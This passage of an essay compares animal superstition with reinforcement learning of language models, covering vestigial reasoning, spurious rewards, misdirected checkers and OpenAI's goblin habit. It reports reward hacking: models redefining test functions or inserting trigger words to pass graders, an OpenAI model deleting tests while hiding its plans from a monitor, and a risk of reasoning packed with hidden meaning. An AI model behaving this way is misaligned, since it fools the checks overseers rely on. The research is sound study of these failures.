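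Useless behavior may persist more easily when it accompanies useful behavior. Catania and Cutts gave people two buttons, only one of which produced rewards, and most people pressed both. They stopped pressing the useless button when a delay kept the useful one from producing a reward immediately after they switched to it. Ingvarsson and Fernandez caution that reinforcement may not have caused the extra presses.

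Accidental reinforcement matters to therapists because one treatment for self-injury is to give the patient attention on a schedule, so that attention no longer depends on self-injury. By chance, the attention could arrive just after self-injury and keep it going. Ingvarsson and Fernandez found that this rarely happens. When it does, therapists can quickly reverse it by withholding the scheduled reward if the problem behavior occurred in the last few seconds.

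They conclude that there is little evidence for accidental reinforcement in either the laboratory or the clinic. One likely reason is that a reward doesn't necessarily strengthen a behavior just by following it closely. If the reward is just as likely without the behavior, the behavior can decline even though rewards sometimes follow it. The same principle matters for language models.

### One score for every token

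Language models are more exposed to coincidence than pigeons because GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. Suppose a model solving algebra problems sometimes opens with "Let us consider this carefully," and the phrase has no effect on the answer. In a group of eight responses with four correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. By luck, the phrase appears in three of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones:

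| Responses with the phrase | Number | Total advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3 | +3 |
| Wrong | 1 | −1 |
| Together | 4 | +2 |

To see what this does to the phrase, treat it as a single choice that the model makes at the start, with probability $q$ of writing it. Let $z_i$ be 1 if response $i$ contains the phrase and 0 if it doesn't. The total push on that choice is

$$\sum_i A_i(z_i - q) = \sum_i A_i z_i - q\sum_i A_i = \sum_i A_i z_i.$$

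The middle term disappears because the advantages in a group add up to zero. Here the push is +2, so the model becomes more likely to write the phrase, although the phrase had no effect on the reward.

The next group may do the opposite. If the phrase appears in four of eight responses and has nothing to do with which ones are correct, the possible splits are:

| In correct responses | In wrong responses | Chance | Push |
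|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1.4% | +4 |
| 3 | 1 | 22.9% | +2 |
| 2 | 2 | 51.4% | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 22.9% | −2 |
| 0 | 4 | 1.4% | −4 |

If each response has the same chance $q$ of containing the phrase, whatever its score, the expected push is $q\sum_i A_i$, which is exactly zero for groups of any size with any number of correct answers. A useless phrase therefore gains nothing on average, because the negative pushes from wrong answers cancel the positive pushes from correct ones.

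It can still last in three ways, the first of which is luck. In the example, a single group typically gives a push of about 1.5, up or down. If these odds stayed the same, 100 groups would typically leave a net push of about 15 in either direction. Averaging many groups into each update smooths out the individual jumps, but some drift remains.

Correlation with success has a stronger effect than luck. Suppose the model tends to write the phrase when it is about to use a method that works. The phrase might then appear in 60 percent of correct responses and 40 percent of wrong ones. In a group with four of each, the expected push is 4 × 0.6 − 4 × 0.4 = 0.8. Over 100 groups, that adds up to 80, far more than luck would usually produce. The phrase would become common even though deleting it would not change the answers.

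GRPO does rule out one misleading correlation. A phrase used mostly on easy problems may appear in a large share of all correct answers, but that alone doesn't strengthen it, because GRPO compares responses to the same problem.

A useless phrase can also persist because nothing penalizes it. If it appears in all eight responses, the total push on it is zero, whatever the scores. So a phrase that the model learned from demonstrations and writes every time can pass through the reward stage almost unchanged.

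These calculations treat the phrase as separate from everything else the model writes. In a real model, the same weights also influence other text, so an update that changes one habit can change another.

### Reasoning the answer may not need

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers usually score only the final answer, so training strengthens or weakens the reasoning along with it. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that much of this text is a leftover of training. The name refers to vestigial organs, which remain in a species after losing their use. On this view, reward strengthens reasoning that accompanied correct answers, whether or not it helped produce them.

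The main example is a model that learned to approve or reject loan applications by a hidden rule, such as approving only Canadians, but often wrote about other things in its reasoning. To test whether the trained model needed this reasoning, Andy Arditi made it answer immediately. With reasoning, its answers followed the rule 99.5 percent of the time. Without reasoning, they followed it 73.6 percent of the time under the original instructions and 81.3 percent under instructions that asked only for a recommendation.

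The post attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format and concludes that the reasoning is vestigial, but that conclusion seems too strong. If guessing is right half the time, the model kept only about half to two-thirds of its advantage over guessing. Some of the text may have been helping, although the model did better with matching instructions, which suggests that the format contributed to the drop.

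The same project offers better evidence that correlation shapes what a model writes. The researchers tried different hidden rules and recorded how often the model mentioned the fact that decided the application. During reward training, these mentions usually became more common if using the fact had tended to go with correct answers beforehand, and rarer if it had tended to go with wrong ones. For example, a model that mentions an applicant's healthy income will probably recommend approval, which is wrong if the hidden rule favors people who are losing money.

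The post gives a more speculative account of an experiment at OpenAI, in which a model could pass programming tasks by deleting the tests. When a monitor penalized it for openly planning to delete them, it wrote long attempts to solve the problem and then deleted the tests. The model may have kept writing these attempts because they had accompanied the deletions that the monitor didn't catch.

A commenter replied that vestigial text would mostly disappear if developers penalized length, rewarded only the final result and tested the model on familiar kinds of problems. The post's author agreed that a length penalty would probably work. So the disagreement is mainly about how training is set up, and the claim is strongest for models trained without a length penalty.

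Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" or "Actually" and try another approach. *Backtracking is Decorative* (2026) found an internal signal that drives this habit. Removing the signal roughly halved backtracking without changing how often the answers were right. This held in several model families and for both mathematical and other reasoning.

That seems to conflict with Gandhi and colleagues' finding that demonstrations of backtracking helped Llama learn Countdown. But backtracking could help a model find correct answers early in training and matter less once it chooses good approaches from the start. The intervention also left half of the backtracking in place, which may have been the useful part.

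The result doesn't show that coincidence produced the habit. In the one model whose circuit the researchers mapped in full, three of the four parts were present before reward training. The habit also appears in many models, whereas habits strengthened by luck should vary between models, as Skinner believed they varied between his birds.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in the middle of a solution. They had another language model, GPT-4o, label more than a million solutions from different stages of training. Only about 6 percent contained a change of strategy, and in mathematics those solutions were much less accurate:

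| Model and task | Accuracy without a change | Accuracy with a change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, mathematics | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, cryptic crosswords | 9.6% | 20.1% |

A model may change strategy because its attempt is already going badly, so the change may not cause the errors. When the researchers compared attempts at the same problem and controlled for sampling randomness, the smallest model's gap in mathematics shrank from 18 points to eight. The crossword advantage shrank to about three points, which could be chance. Telling the smallest model to reconsider raised its accuracy in mathematics from 32.2 to 40.6 percent, so reconsidering can help.

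GRPO should make text that tends to accompany wrong answers less likely. The models' changes of strategy didn't become more common during training, so there is no sign that reward was accidentally reinforcing them.

Useless text may shrink without a length penalty. Singh, Singha and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning*, trained models on programming, school mathematics and commonsense questions, and rewarded only correct answers. The reasoning grew longer as accuracy improved, then became shorter. The trained models kept their performance when the researchers turned the reasoning off. The reasoning may have shrunk because shorter solutions leave less room for mistakes and so would be rewarded slightly more often.

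But as the reasoning became shorter, the models got worse at tasks they weren't being trained on. Longer training can cause such forgetting for other reasons, so the shorter reasoning may not be the cause. Still, a trainer who wants to cut reasoning that one task no longer needs should first check whether the model needs it for other tasks.

### Hack attempts inside correct answers

The clearest example of a needless habit comes from programming. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a grader that had a known flaw. If the model's program defined its own testing function, the grader would run that function instead of the real tests. This could let a wrong program pass, but a correct program that defined a testing function would have passed without it.

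The researchers began with a copy of the model that was already hacking in about a quarter of its responses. They trained it for 40 more steps under different rules. Under two of the rules, they checked every passing program against the real tests, and the rules differed only in what a caught hack earned. These are the shares of all responses in the last ten steps, with three runs for each checked rule:

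| Reward for a caught hack | Responses with a hack attempt | Correct responses with a needless attempt |
|---|---|---|
| No check, so hacks earn full reward | 98.28% | 36.95% |
| Same as an ordinary failure | 43.01%, 1.80%, 15.08% | 16.29%, 0.27%, 5.31% |
| Less than an ordinary failure | 0.12%, 0%, 0% | 0.08%, 0%, 0% |

Without a check, every correct answer contained a hack attempt. This isn't superstition, because always including an attempt increases the model's reward. The attempt makes no difference when the program is right, but it gets many wrong programs rewarded.

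Giving a caught hack the same reward as a failure removes this benefit, and the attempts become much more like Skinner's idea of superstition. They no longer earned anything, yet they persisted in all three runs, partly in correct answers that still earned full reward. Their final rates varied widely between runs. We would roughly expect this if reward did little, on average, to strengthen or weaken the habit, although three runs can't establish that.

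The stricter rule lowered the reward only for hacks that failed the real tests. Correct answers that included a needless hack attempt still got full reward, but those attempts disappeared too. Suppose a group of eight has four correct and four wrong programs, and two of each contain a hack attempt. In these experiments, a correct program earned 3.5 and a failure 0.5. If a caught hack also earns 0.5, each correct program has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages of the four programs with attempts sum to 2 − 2 = 0, so the net push on attempts is zero.

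If a caught hack receives −2.5 instead, the mean falls to 1.25 and the standard deviation rises to 2.49. Each correct program then has an advantage of +0.90, each ordinary failure −0.30 and each hack −1.51. The push on attempts is 2 × 0.90 − 2 × 1.51, or about −1.2, so the model becomes less likely to write an attempt, including in programs that would have been correct.

The stricter rule did better in every run, but the difference ranged from 2 to 43 percentage points, too widely to predict how much such a penalty would help another model. Li and colleagues also relied on a trustworthy second set of tests. If the stricter check had blind spots, the model could learn to exploit those instead.

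### Finding useless habits and removing them

The direct way to test whether text is useful is to remove it and see whether the answers get worse. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes such a test by Weiyan Shi and colleagues. Between 30 and 60 percent of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on the models' answers to mathematics questions, and cutting half the steps barely lowered performance.

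Deleting text also gives a model less computation before it answers, so a useful second test replaces the text with filler of the same length. Quanta Magazine describes another experiment, by William Merrill and others, in which strings of dots could work in place of written reasoning. If a model does worse after deletion but not after replacement, it needed the extra tokens but not the words.

Finding no change in the score is also weak evidence that the phrase has no effect, unless the test is large. If a model gets half its answers right, and the test compares 500 answers with the phrase to 500 without it, the measured difference between the two scores will typically be off by about three points. Reliably detecting a loss of two points takes several thousand answers of each kind.

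Older results may not apply to current models either. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told the magazine that a training quirk caused a weakness Apple researchers had reported, and that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have it. Apple's experiments weren't removal tests, but trainers still need to repeat removal tests on the models they use.

Once a trainer knows that the text is useless, a small length penalty can train the model to drop it. Under GRPO, though, a tiny penalty can have as much effect as the tiny formatting bonus did. If all eight responses are correct and one is slightly longer than the rest, training discourages the longer one as strongly as if it were the only wrong answer.

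The same thing happens when all eight answers are wrong, so the model learns to give short wrong answers to the problems where longer reasoning might have helped. Penalizing length only in correct answers avoids this.

Penalizing length has other risks. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* warns that a model might learn to pack hidden meaning into fewer words, which would make its reasoning harder for people to follow. It also points out that readers can still learn something from useless text about what the model learned to consider, much as a biologist can learn about an earlier animal from a fossil.

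The therapists' remedy applies more directly to a habit that the trainer can name and detect. Therapists withhold a scheduled reward when the problem behavior has just occurred. Similarly, a trainer can withhold the reward from any response that contains the habit, even if its answer is right. Responses with the habit then always get the lower score, so GRPO pushes against the habit whenever other responses in the group earn the reward. If the trainer describes the habit vaguely, the software might also withhold the reward from useful text that looks similar.

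Animal trainers deal with shared credit by marking the exact moment when the animal does the right thing. A dog trainer clicks as the dog sits and gives it a treat a few seconds later. From the click, the dog can learn which of its actions earned the treat. *Alignment Fine-Tuning*, a forum post by a neuroscientist with 20 years of experience training rats and mice, proposes something similar for language models. A person would mark the token or passage where the model began to go right or wrong, instead of rating the whole response. The author's laboratory uses a beep as the signal, and as long as the beeps are reliable, the animals don't need food every time.

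The post offers this as an idea to test and has no data on models. The mechanism would also differ, because a click works through the animal's learned expectation of food, while a score on a passage changes the model's weights directly. The hard part is knowing which passages deserve credit. A dog trainer can see the dog sit, but a person reading a long proof may not know which line made it succeed.

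Sampling can help with that. The post suggests returning the model to the point just before it went wrong and letting it continue. A trainer could use the same method to measure how much a phrase contributes to success, by generating many continuations from one point, half with the phrase and half without. If both halves succeed equally often, the phrase should get no credit. This takes a great deal of computation, and scoring small pieces of text doesn't always help, as the experiments with bonuses for single tokens showed.

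### Does the term fit models better than pigeons?

Accidental reinforcement describes how reward works in language models better than it does in Skinner's birds. In the group of eight, the useless phrase became more likely because it happened to appear in successful responses, which follows from the update rule. Skinner had to infer the process from what his birds did, and natural food-seeking explains most of that behavior better.

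The term "superstitious" is much less secure as an explanation of lasting habits. When every reward is accurate, the effects of chance tend to cancel out under GRPO (random rewards raise separate problems). The habits that researchers have documented also had other origins, so "leftover" describes them better. Much of the mechanism for backtracking existed before reward training, the hack attempts had once earned reward, and the loan model was instructed to write out its reasoning.

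The likeness is therefore partial. In both cases, useless behavior persists, and taking away a reward when it occurs can remove it. The pigeons were an exception. They kept returning to the feeder even when doing so canceled their food, which suggests that coincidence hadn't caused the behavior.

Researchers could test models for true superstition more cleanly than they can test pigeons. They could train ten copies from the same weights, with the same problems and rewards but different random draws, and compare the useless habits each develops. Habits due to luck should differ from copy to copy. If all ten copies develop the same habit, something other than coincidence is maintaining it, as Timberlake and Lucas concluded when their pigeons all bobbed and stepped along the same wall.

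## Random and misdirected rewards

When ten copies of a model all develop the same odd habit, luck is an unlikely cause, and the reward may be responsible. The word "superstitious", which people often apply to any such habit, covers three situations that need different remedies.

Even a sound reward can make a useless phrase spread if the phrase appears in correct answers by coincidence. A random reward doesn't depend on anything the learner does, much like the food Skinner's pigeons received on a timer. A misdirected reward does depend on behavior, but it favors the wrong kind. If a father gives his daughter a toy whenever she screams, and she screams more, she has correctly learned that screaming gets her toys, so her behavior isn't superstitious.

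A trainer can tell a misdirected reward from the other two by adding the suspicious feature to a response and changing nothing else. Write $y$ for the original response and $y^{+}$ for the edited copy. The reward favors the feature by

$$\Delta = E[r(y^{+})] - E[r(y)],$$

where $E$ is the average over many scorings. Under a random reward, $\Delta$ is zero for every feature. Under a sound reward, it is zero for a useless feature. Under a misdirected reward, it is positive even though the feature makes the answer no better.

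### Coin flips that raised test scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, and replaced the answer key with a coin flip. Each response earned 1 or 0 with equal probability, whatever it contained. The model started at 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, and true rewards raised it by 29.1. Other dubious rewards also worked:

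| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The model's most common answer in 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 points |
| A wrong answer the model had often given | 24.1 points |
| A coin flip | 21.4 points |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 points |

Assigning rewards by coin flip produces plenty of updates, because about 99 percent of groups of eight responses contain both ones and zeros. But the average effect of these updates should be zero, since a response is as likely to get a positive advantage as a negative one. This holds even if most of the rewarded answers were right because, as Shao and colleagues point out, most of the penalized answers would then have been right too.

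The model's use of code may help explain the result. Before reward training, 65 percent of its answers contained Python, although it couldn't run code. It wrote a program, then predicted its output. Answers with code were right 60.9 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for those without. (One table in the paper gives 35 percent for answers without code, but only 28 fits the overall score.) Under random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6 percent.

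If accuracy had not changed on either answers with code or answers without it, this shift would have raised the score to about 59.5 percent, accounting for roughly half the gain. An experiment without any training supports a causal role for code. When the researchers made the model open every answer with "Let's solve this using Python," its score rose from 49.4 to 64.4 percent. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8 to 15.2 percent.

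Random rewards produced little or no gain in Llama and OLMo models, and sometimes made them worse. Two of the OLMo models had no useful coding habit for the rewards to strengthen. OLMo2-7B never wrote code in its solutions. A fine-tuned version wrote code in 98 percent of its answers, but only 21 percent of those were correct, compared with 40 percent of its answers without code.

### Rival explanations for the gain

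Shao and colleagues left the exact mechanism behind the gain open in 2025, but their revised abstract of February 2026 attributes the gain to clipping, GRPO's cap on how far one round of updates can usefully raise a token's probability. With a 20 percent cap, a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, but one at 0.01 can gain only 0.002. Without the cap, random rewards would push tokens up and down equally, so clipping could favor text that was already likely.

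To test this, the researchers disabled clipping in three ways. None of the runs reproduced the gain or the rise in code over 650 steps. But when they repeated training without clipping from other random seeds, some runs improved and others got worse. Clipping may therefore make the gain more reliable without being necessary for it.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculate a limit on the bias that clipping can introduce and argue that this bias is too small to teach the model anything useful. They say clipping makes the model's output less varied, but that this doesn't by itself improve accuracy.

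Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, propose instead that Qwen had memorized the test questions. They gave models the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing part word for word in 54.6 percent of cases and gave the right answer in 53.6 percent. For Llama3.1-8B, the figures were 3.8 and 2.4 percent. Qwen completed none of the questions in LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems.

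Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Rewarding correct answers steadily improved Qwen's accuracy on them. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model. The gain in Shao's experiments was also much smaller on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended. Rewards other than those for matching the answer key changed Qwen's score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

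A low starting score can also exaggerate the gain from reward training. Wu and colleagues found that the standard chat format lowered Qwen's accuracy before reward training, and that much of the apparent gain only restored the accuracy it had without the format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to Shao's work, reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the evaluation prompt raised the same model's performance by 19.4 percent without any training.

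Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorization inside the model. They tracked perplexity, which falls as a model gives a text higher probability. As they trained Qwen on incorrect rewards, the perplexity of the MATH-500 answers fell, while that of the questions and answers together rose. Llama and OLMo did not show this divergence. The researchers also found neurons in Qwen's middle layers that they could adjust to raise or lower its performance on the memorized tests.

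This is good evidence that recall contributes to the gain, but it probably overstates how much. Yan and colleagues counted a question as memorized if the model got it wrong before training and right afterward, which would also include questions the model merely learned to answer in the right format. They found a small gain on LiveMathBench too, which they think may come from better formatting or from abilities the model wasn't using.

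Chen and colleagues put more weight on how strong the model already is, and report gains in Llama and QwQ models as well as Qwen. If a model gets six of eight answers wrong, rewards assigned by coin flip will go to three wrong answers on average. If it gets only one wrong, the average is 0.5. A strong model therefore has fewer mistakes that random rewards can reinforce. This explains why random rewards might do a strong model little harm, but it explains less well why they would help.

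Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, have the best evidence that neither memorized answers nor current accuracy is the whole story. They took copies of OLMo-2-7B that its developers had released from different points in its training, and trained each one on newly generated arithmetic word problems. One copy came from the end of general training on web text. Another came from slightly later, after the developers had begun to add more carefully chosen material:

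| Copy of OLMo-2-7B | Starting accuracy | Average gain, true rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in web-text training | – | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| End of web-text training | 2.5% | 79.5 points | 4.3 points |
| Soon after the new material | 13.5% | – | 26.8 points |

The last gain, of 26.8 points, came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59 and 77.5 percent. Random rewards weren't dependable even at this stage, since the average change across 12 copies from it ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to that gain, and only three copies gained more than ten points.

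Mao and colleagues also gave the two later copies the same responses with the same coin flips. The weaker copy gained 0.6 points on average and the stronger one 4.5 when the weaker copy had written the responses. The gains were 2.9 and 13.7 when the stronger copy had written them. Both copies learned from the same mistakes rewarded by chance, so the number of those mistakes can't explain the difference between the copies.

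In one experiment, the researchers replaced every training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a math problem step by step. In its best run, one copy of the model still improved its score from 20.5 percent to 68.5 percent. When they removed the instruction too, no run rose above 23 percent. Random tokens can't teach arithmetic, so the training must have made the model better at using what it already knew. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that it may only have learned to write out its answers more reliably. The best run's score also overstates how well the method works, because a trainer needs an answer key to know which run is best.

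Gupta and Joshi list the mechanism as an open disagreement, and it still is. Memorization probably explains much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, since the model can answer half the questions without reading to the end. It can't explain OLMo's gains on newly generated problems. The three explanations are also compatible, because clipping could favor likely text whether it is a memorized answer or a useful method. The researchers mostly agree that random rewards bring out behavior the model already has.

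### Animals that drift toward their natural habits

Rewards meant to teach something else can bring out old behavior in animals too. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, ran a business that trained animals for shows and advertisements. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (1961), they described a raccoon that had to pick up coins and drop them into a metal box for food. It easily learned to pick up one coin but was reluctant to let go. It rubbed the coin against the inside of the box, pulled it out and clutched it for several seconds. When the Brelands required two coins, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box. This habit grew worse even though it earned no food.

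Pigs learned to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank for food. At first they did so eagerly, but over weeks they began dropping the coins on the way, pushing them with their snouts and tossing them in the air. When the Brelands made a pig hungrier, the habit became stronger. The pig eventually took so long to deliver the coins that it didn't earn enough food in a day.

Raccoons rub and wash food, and pigs root for it. The Brelands concluded that learned behavior tends to drift toward an animal's natural way of getting food, and called this instinctive drift. Their paper reports examples from commercial training rather than a controlled experiment, but they saw the same kind of failure in several species.

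In both Qwen's coding habit and this drift, an existing behavior became more common without earning more reward, but the causes differ. The raccoon's coins came to signal food, and it began to treat them like food, much as the pigeons pecked a lit key even when pecking canceled their grain. Nothing comparable happens in GRPO, where an update changes the probability of text directly.

The remedies differ too. The Brelands' animals drifted even though they got food for the right behavior. In Shao's experiments, true rewards also made Qwen write more code at first, but the code then became less common as the model got better at solving problems in words. A habit that lowers a model's reward gets a negative advantage, so an accurate reward discourages it. Although the likeness is only partial, it suggests that it's useful to find out what a learner tends to do before training, because that behavior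 may return under a reward that wasn't meant to encourage it.

### A checker that rewards a word

A misdirected reward can do far more damage than a noisy one. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two models on long sums of decimal numbers and deliberately added errors to the program that checked the answers. In some runs the errors were random. In others the checker accepted any response that contained a certain word, even if the sum was wrong. These are the shares of correct answers on new problems:

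| What the checker did | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepted half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejected half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Accepted answers within 10 percent of the truth | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything with "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted anything with "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

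Random errors did limited harm because correct answers still earned more on average. If the checker accepts a share $a$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $b$ of correct ones, the average difference in reward between a correct and a wrong answer is

$$J = 1 - a - b.$$

Accepting every correct answer and half of the wrong ones leaves $J$ at 0.5, so correct answers still earn more reward on average. A coin flip also rejects half of the correct answers, which makes $J$ zero. But we can't use this formula to predict what happens when the model learns to cause grading errors, because $a$ then changes during training.

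Under the "Certainly" rule, the model kept solving the sums but began its responses with that word. Once every attempt in a group contained it, all of them earned the reward, so every advantage was zero and the model stopped improving. Under the "python" rule, the model instead wrote Python-like code, invented a number for the output and gave that as its answer. The reward strengthened this whole routine along with the word.

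Shao and colleagues had also rewarded Qwen2.5-Math for using the word "python", whether or not the answer was right, and its accuracy went up. In both experiments the reward made code more common, but Qwen2.5-Math, unlike Egashira's models, was good at predicting what its code would print.

Egashira and colleagues measured this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They scored responses with an accurate checker, calculated the advantages, and averaged them over the set $S$ of responses that contained the trigger:

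$$C = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} A_i^{\text{true}}.$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than the others. They then trained OLMo3-7B once for each of 51 three-word phrases, always rewarding the phrase whether or not the sum was right. Four of them show the range of results:

| Rewarded phrase | Share of responses before training | Conditional advantage | Correct after training |
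|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Common phrases that went with wrong answers tended to ruin the model. After training on "reason step by," it copied its instructions repeatedly and never gave an answer. Phrases that went with correct answers usually left it stuck partway. Rare phrases that went with wrong answers tended to disappear before they did any harm, which is surprising because the checker always rewarded them. The model may have learned to add correctly before it had written these phrases often enough to benefit.

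A similar race could explain why the models did not exploit "python" when it was rewarded only half the time. Egashira and colleagues found that training then went almost as well as with an accurate checker. At first, using the trigger was rewarded 50 percent of the time and trying to solve the sums only about 20 percent. But the trigger was uncommon, and solving the sums could be rewarded more often once accuracy passed 50 percent. When the trigger was rewarded 80 percent of the time, Qwen began to collapse and then partly recovered after about 100 steps, which fits the same explanation. This result is only for "python," so it doesn't show that triggers rewarded half the time are safe in general.

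A model also can't exploit a trigger it never writes. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word "python" during training, and it learned about as well as it did with an accurate checker. The rule about starting repertoires applies here too, but in this case the missing behavior helped by keeping the model from learning to exploit the trigger.

The best remedy was to use an accurate checker, even occasionally. Using it on every tenth step prevented most of the stalling, but preventing the "python" collapse required it on every second step. In most of these runs, the models kept the trigger and learned to include it in correct solutions, because that satisfied both checkers.

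All of this is ordinary learning from the wrong reward, and the comparison with behavior analysis holds. The girl who gets toys by screaming and the model that gets rewards by writing "python" both do more of what is rewarded. In both cases the remedy is to stop rewarding that behavior and reward the desired behavior instead.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

In November 2025, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. The company began checking for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include those words. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent since the release, and its use of "gremlin" by 52 percent. Most of the uses were harmless metaphors, and nobody was very worried.

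The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and this time the company found where they were concentrated. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one option, "Nerdy," told the model to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy responses were 2.5 percent of the total but contained 66.7 percent of the goblins. On average, they had about 78 times as many goblins as other responses.

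OpenAI had trained the personality with a separate reward. To see whether this reward favored the creatures, the company compared responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that contained neither word. In 76.2 percent of the datasets it checked, the reward gave higher scores to the responses with the creature words. Only comparisons within a task mattered, because GRPO-style training compares responses to the same task.

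The goblins also spread to responses outside the Nerdy setting, where that reward didn't apply. As they became more common under the Nerdy instructions, they increased by nearly the same proportion in responses without those instructions. For example, a rise from 1 to 3 percent of Nerdy responses would come with a rise from about 0.01 to 0.03 percent of the others. Both rates would triple, but goblins would still be rare outside the Nerdy setting. The spread isn't surprising, since both kinds of response come from the same weights.

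A habit that had grown under reward could also return to the models by imitation, without further reward. This is because developers often reuse a model's responses as demonstrations for later training. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples with goblins and gremlins. It also found suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

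OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creatures, and filtered creature words from the training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. That model never had a Nerdy option but still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them to its programming tool, Codex.

Under the Nerdy reward, mentions of goblins tended to go with higher scores, so the model was learning from a real pattern in its rewards. A coincidence would be unlikely to favor the same words in three-quarters of the datasets. The mentions were therefore not superstitious behavior, even though they served no purpose for users.

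OpenAI's comparison doesn't show whether the reward favored creature words themselves or playful writing that often included them. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same response and scoring it again would tell these apart. If the score fell, the word itself was earning reward. If the score stayed the same, the word was only appearing alongside whatever earned the reward, like a useless phrase that a model tends to write when it is about to succeed.

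Either way, the Nerdy goblins came from a reward with a flaw that the model could learn. Shared weights and copied demonstrations then carried the goblins into other settings. Behavior analysts would call this spread generalization. Teachers usually want it and often have trouble getting it, but unwanted behavior generalizes just as well.

### Finding the cause of a strange habit

The easiest check is to compare scores with and without the feature. A trainer can start by comparing existing responses to the same task, as OpenAI did. If those with the feature score higher, the trainer can then edit the feature in or out of individual responses and score them again, which gives a direct estimate of $\Delta$. The trainer also needs a more accurate measure of quality than the reward, such as a stricter set of tests or a careful person's review. If the feature raises the reward but not the quality,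 the reward is misdirected, but if it raises both, the habit may be worth keeping.

When the feature makes no difference to the reward, the trainer can train a copy of the model on random rewards and see whether it develops the same habit. If it does, the accurate reward didn't cause the habit. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends such a control for research on reward training generally. One copy isn't enough, since only half of Mao's eight runs improved.

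Coin flips make a slightly unfair control because they produce more updates. A group produces an update only when its scores are mixed, which happens in about 99 percent of groups of eight with coin flips, compared with 57 percent when an accurate checker scores problems that the model solves 90 percent of the time. A trainer can avoid this by shuffling the real scores within each group. The advantages keep the same sizes but no longer depend on which response was right.

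Animal laboratories have long used an even stricter version, called a yoked control. One animal's actions determine when both it and a partner receive a treatment, and the partner's actions have no effect. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) applies this to two copies of a language model. One copy had a 90 percent chance of a reward when it gave a particular sequence of answers and a 10 percent chance otherwise. The other copy received the same rewards regardless of its answers. The experiment tests whether control over rewards affects later learning, but the same design would also show whether a habit depends on the link between behavior and reward.

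Finally, a trainer who wants to draw conclusions about a method should repeat the experiment in several model families, which researchers often don't do. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. A gain that appears only in Qwen models probably comes from something they learned earlier. Problems written after the model's training data ended help rule out memorized answers, as does Wu's test of cutting each question off partway. The trainer can also measure the starting score with several task prompts to see whether training taught the model anything that better instructions wouldn't have.

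The results point to different remedies:

| Cause | Does adding the feature raise the reward? | Does the habit recur across copies? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence under a sound reward | No | It varies | Average over more responses, or penalize the habit |
| Random reward | No | Often, if it was already common | Restore the link between reward and quality |
| Misdirected reward | Yes | Usually, if the model can find it | Correct the reward and retrain |

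A habit copied from demonstrations may fit none of these rows, so the trainer should also count how often the habit appears in the fine-tuning data. If it is common there, correcting the reward will do little until someone removes it from the demonstrations.

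## Withdrawing a reward: does behavior surge?

Correcting a misdirected reward usually means no longer rewarding some habit. Behavior analysts call this extinction, and many of them expect an extinction burst, a temporary rise in the behavior before it declines. If the father stops giving his daughter toys for screaming, she may scream louder and more often for a while before she gives up. A developer who withdraws a reward from a language model may wonder whether to expect a burst too.

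### How often bursts occur

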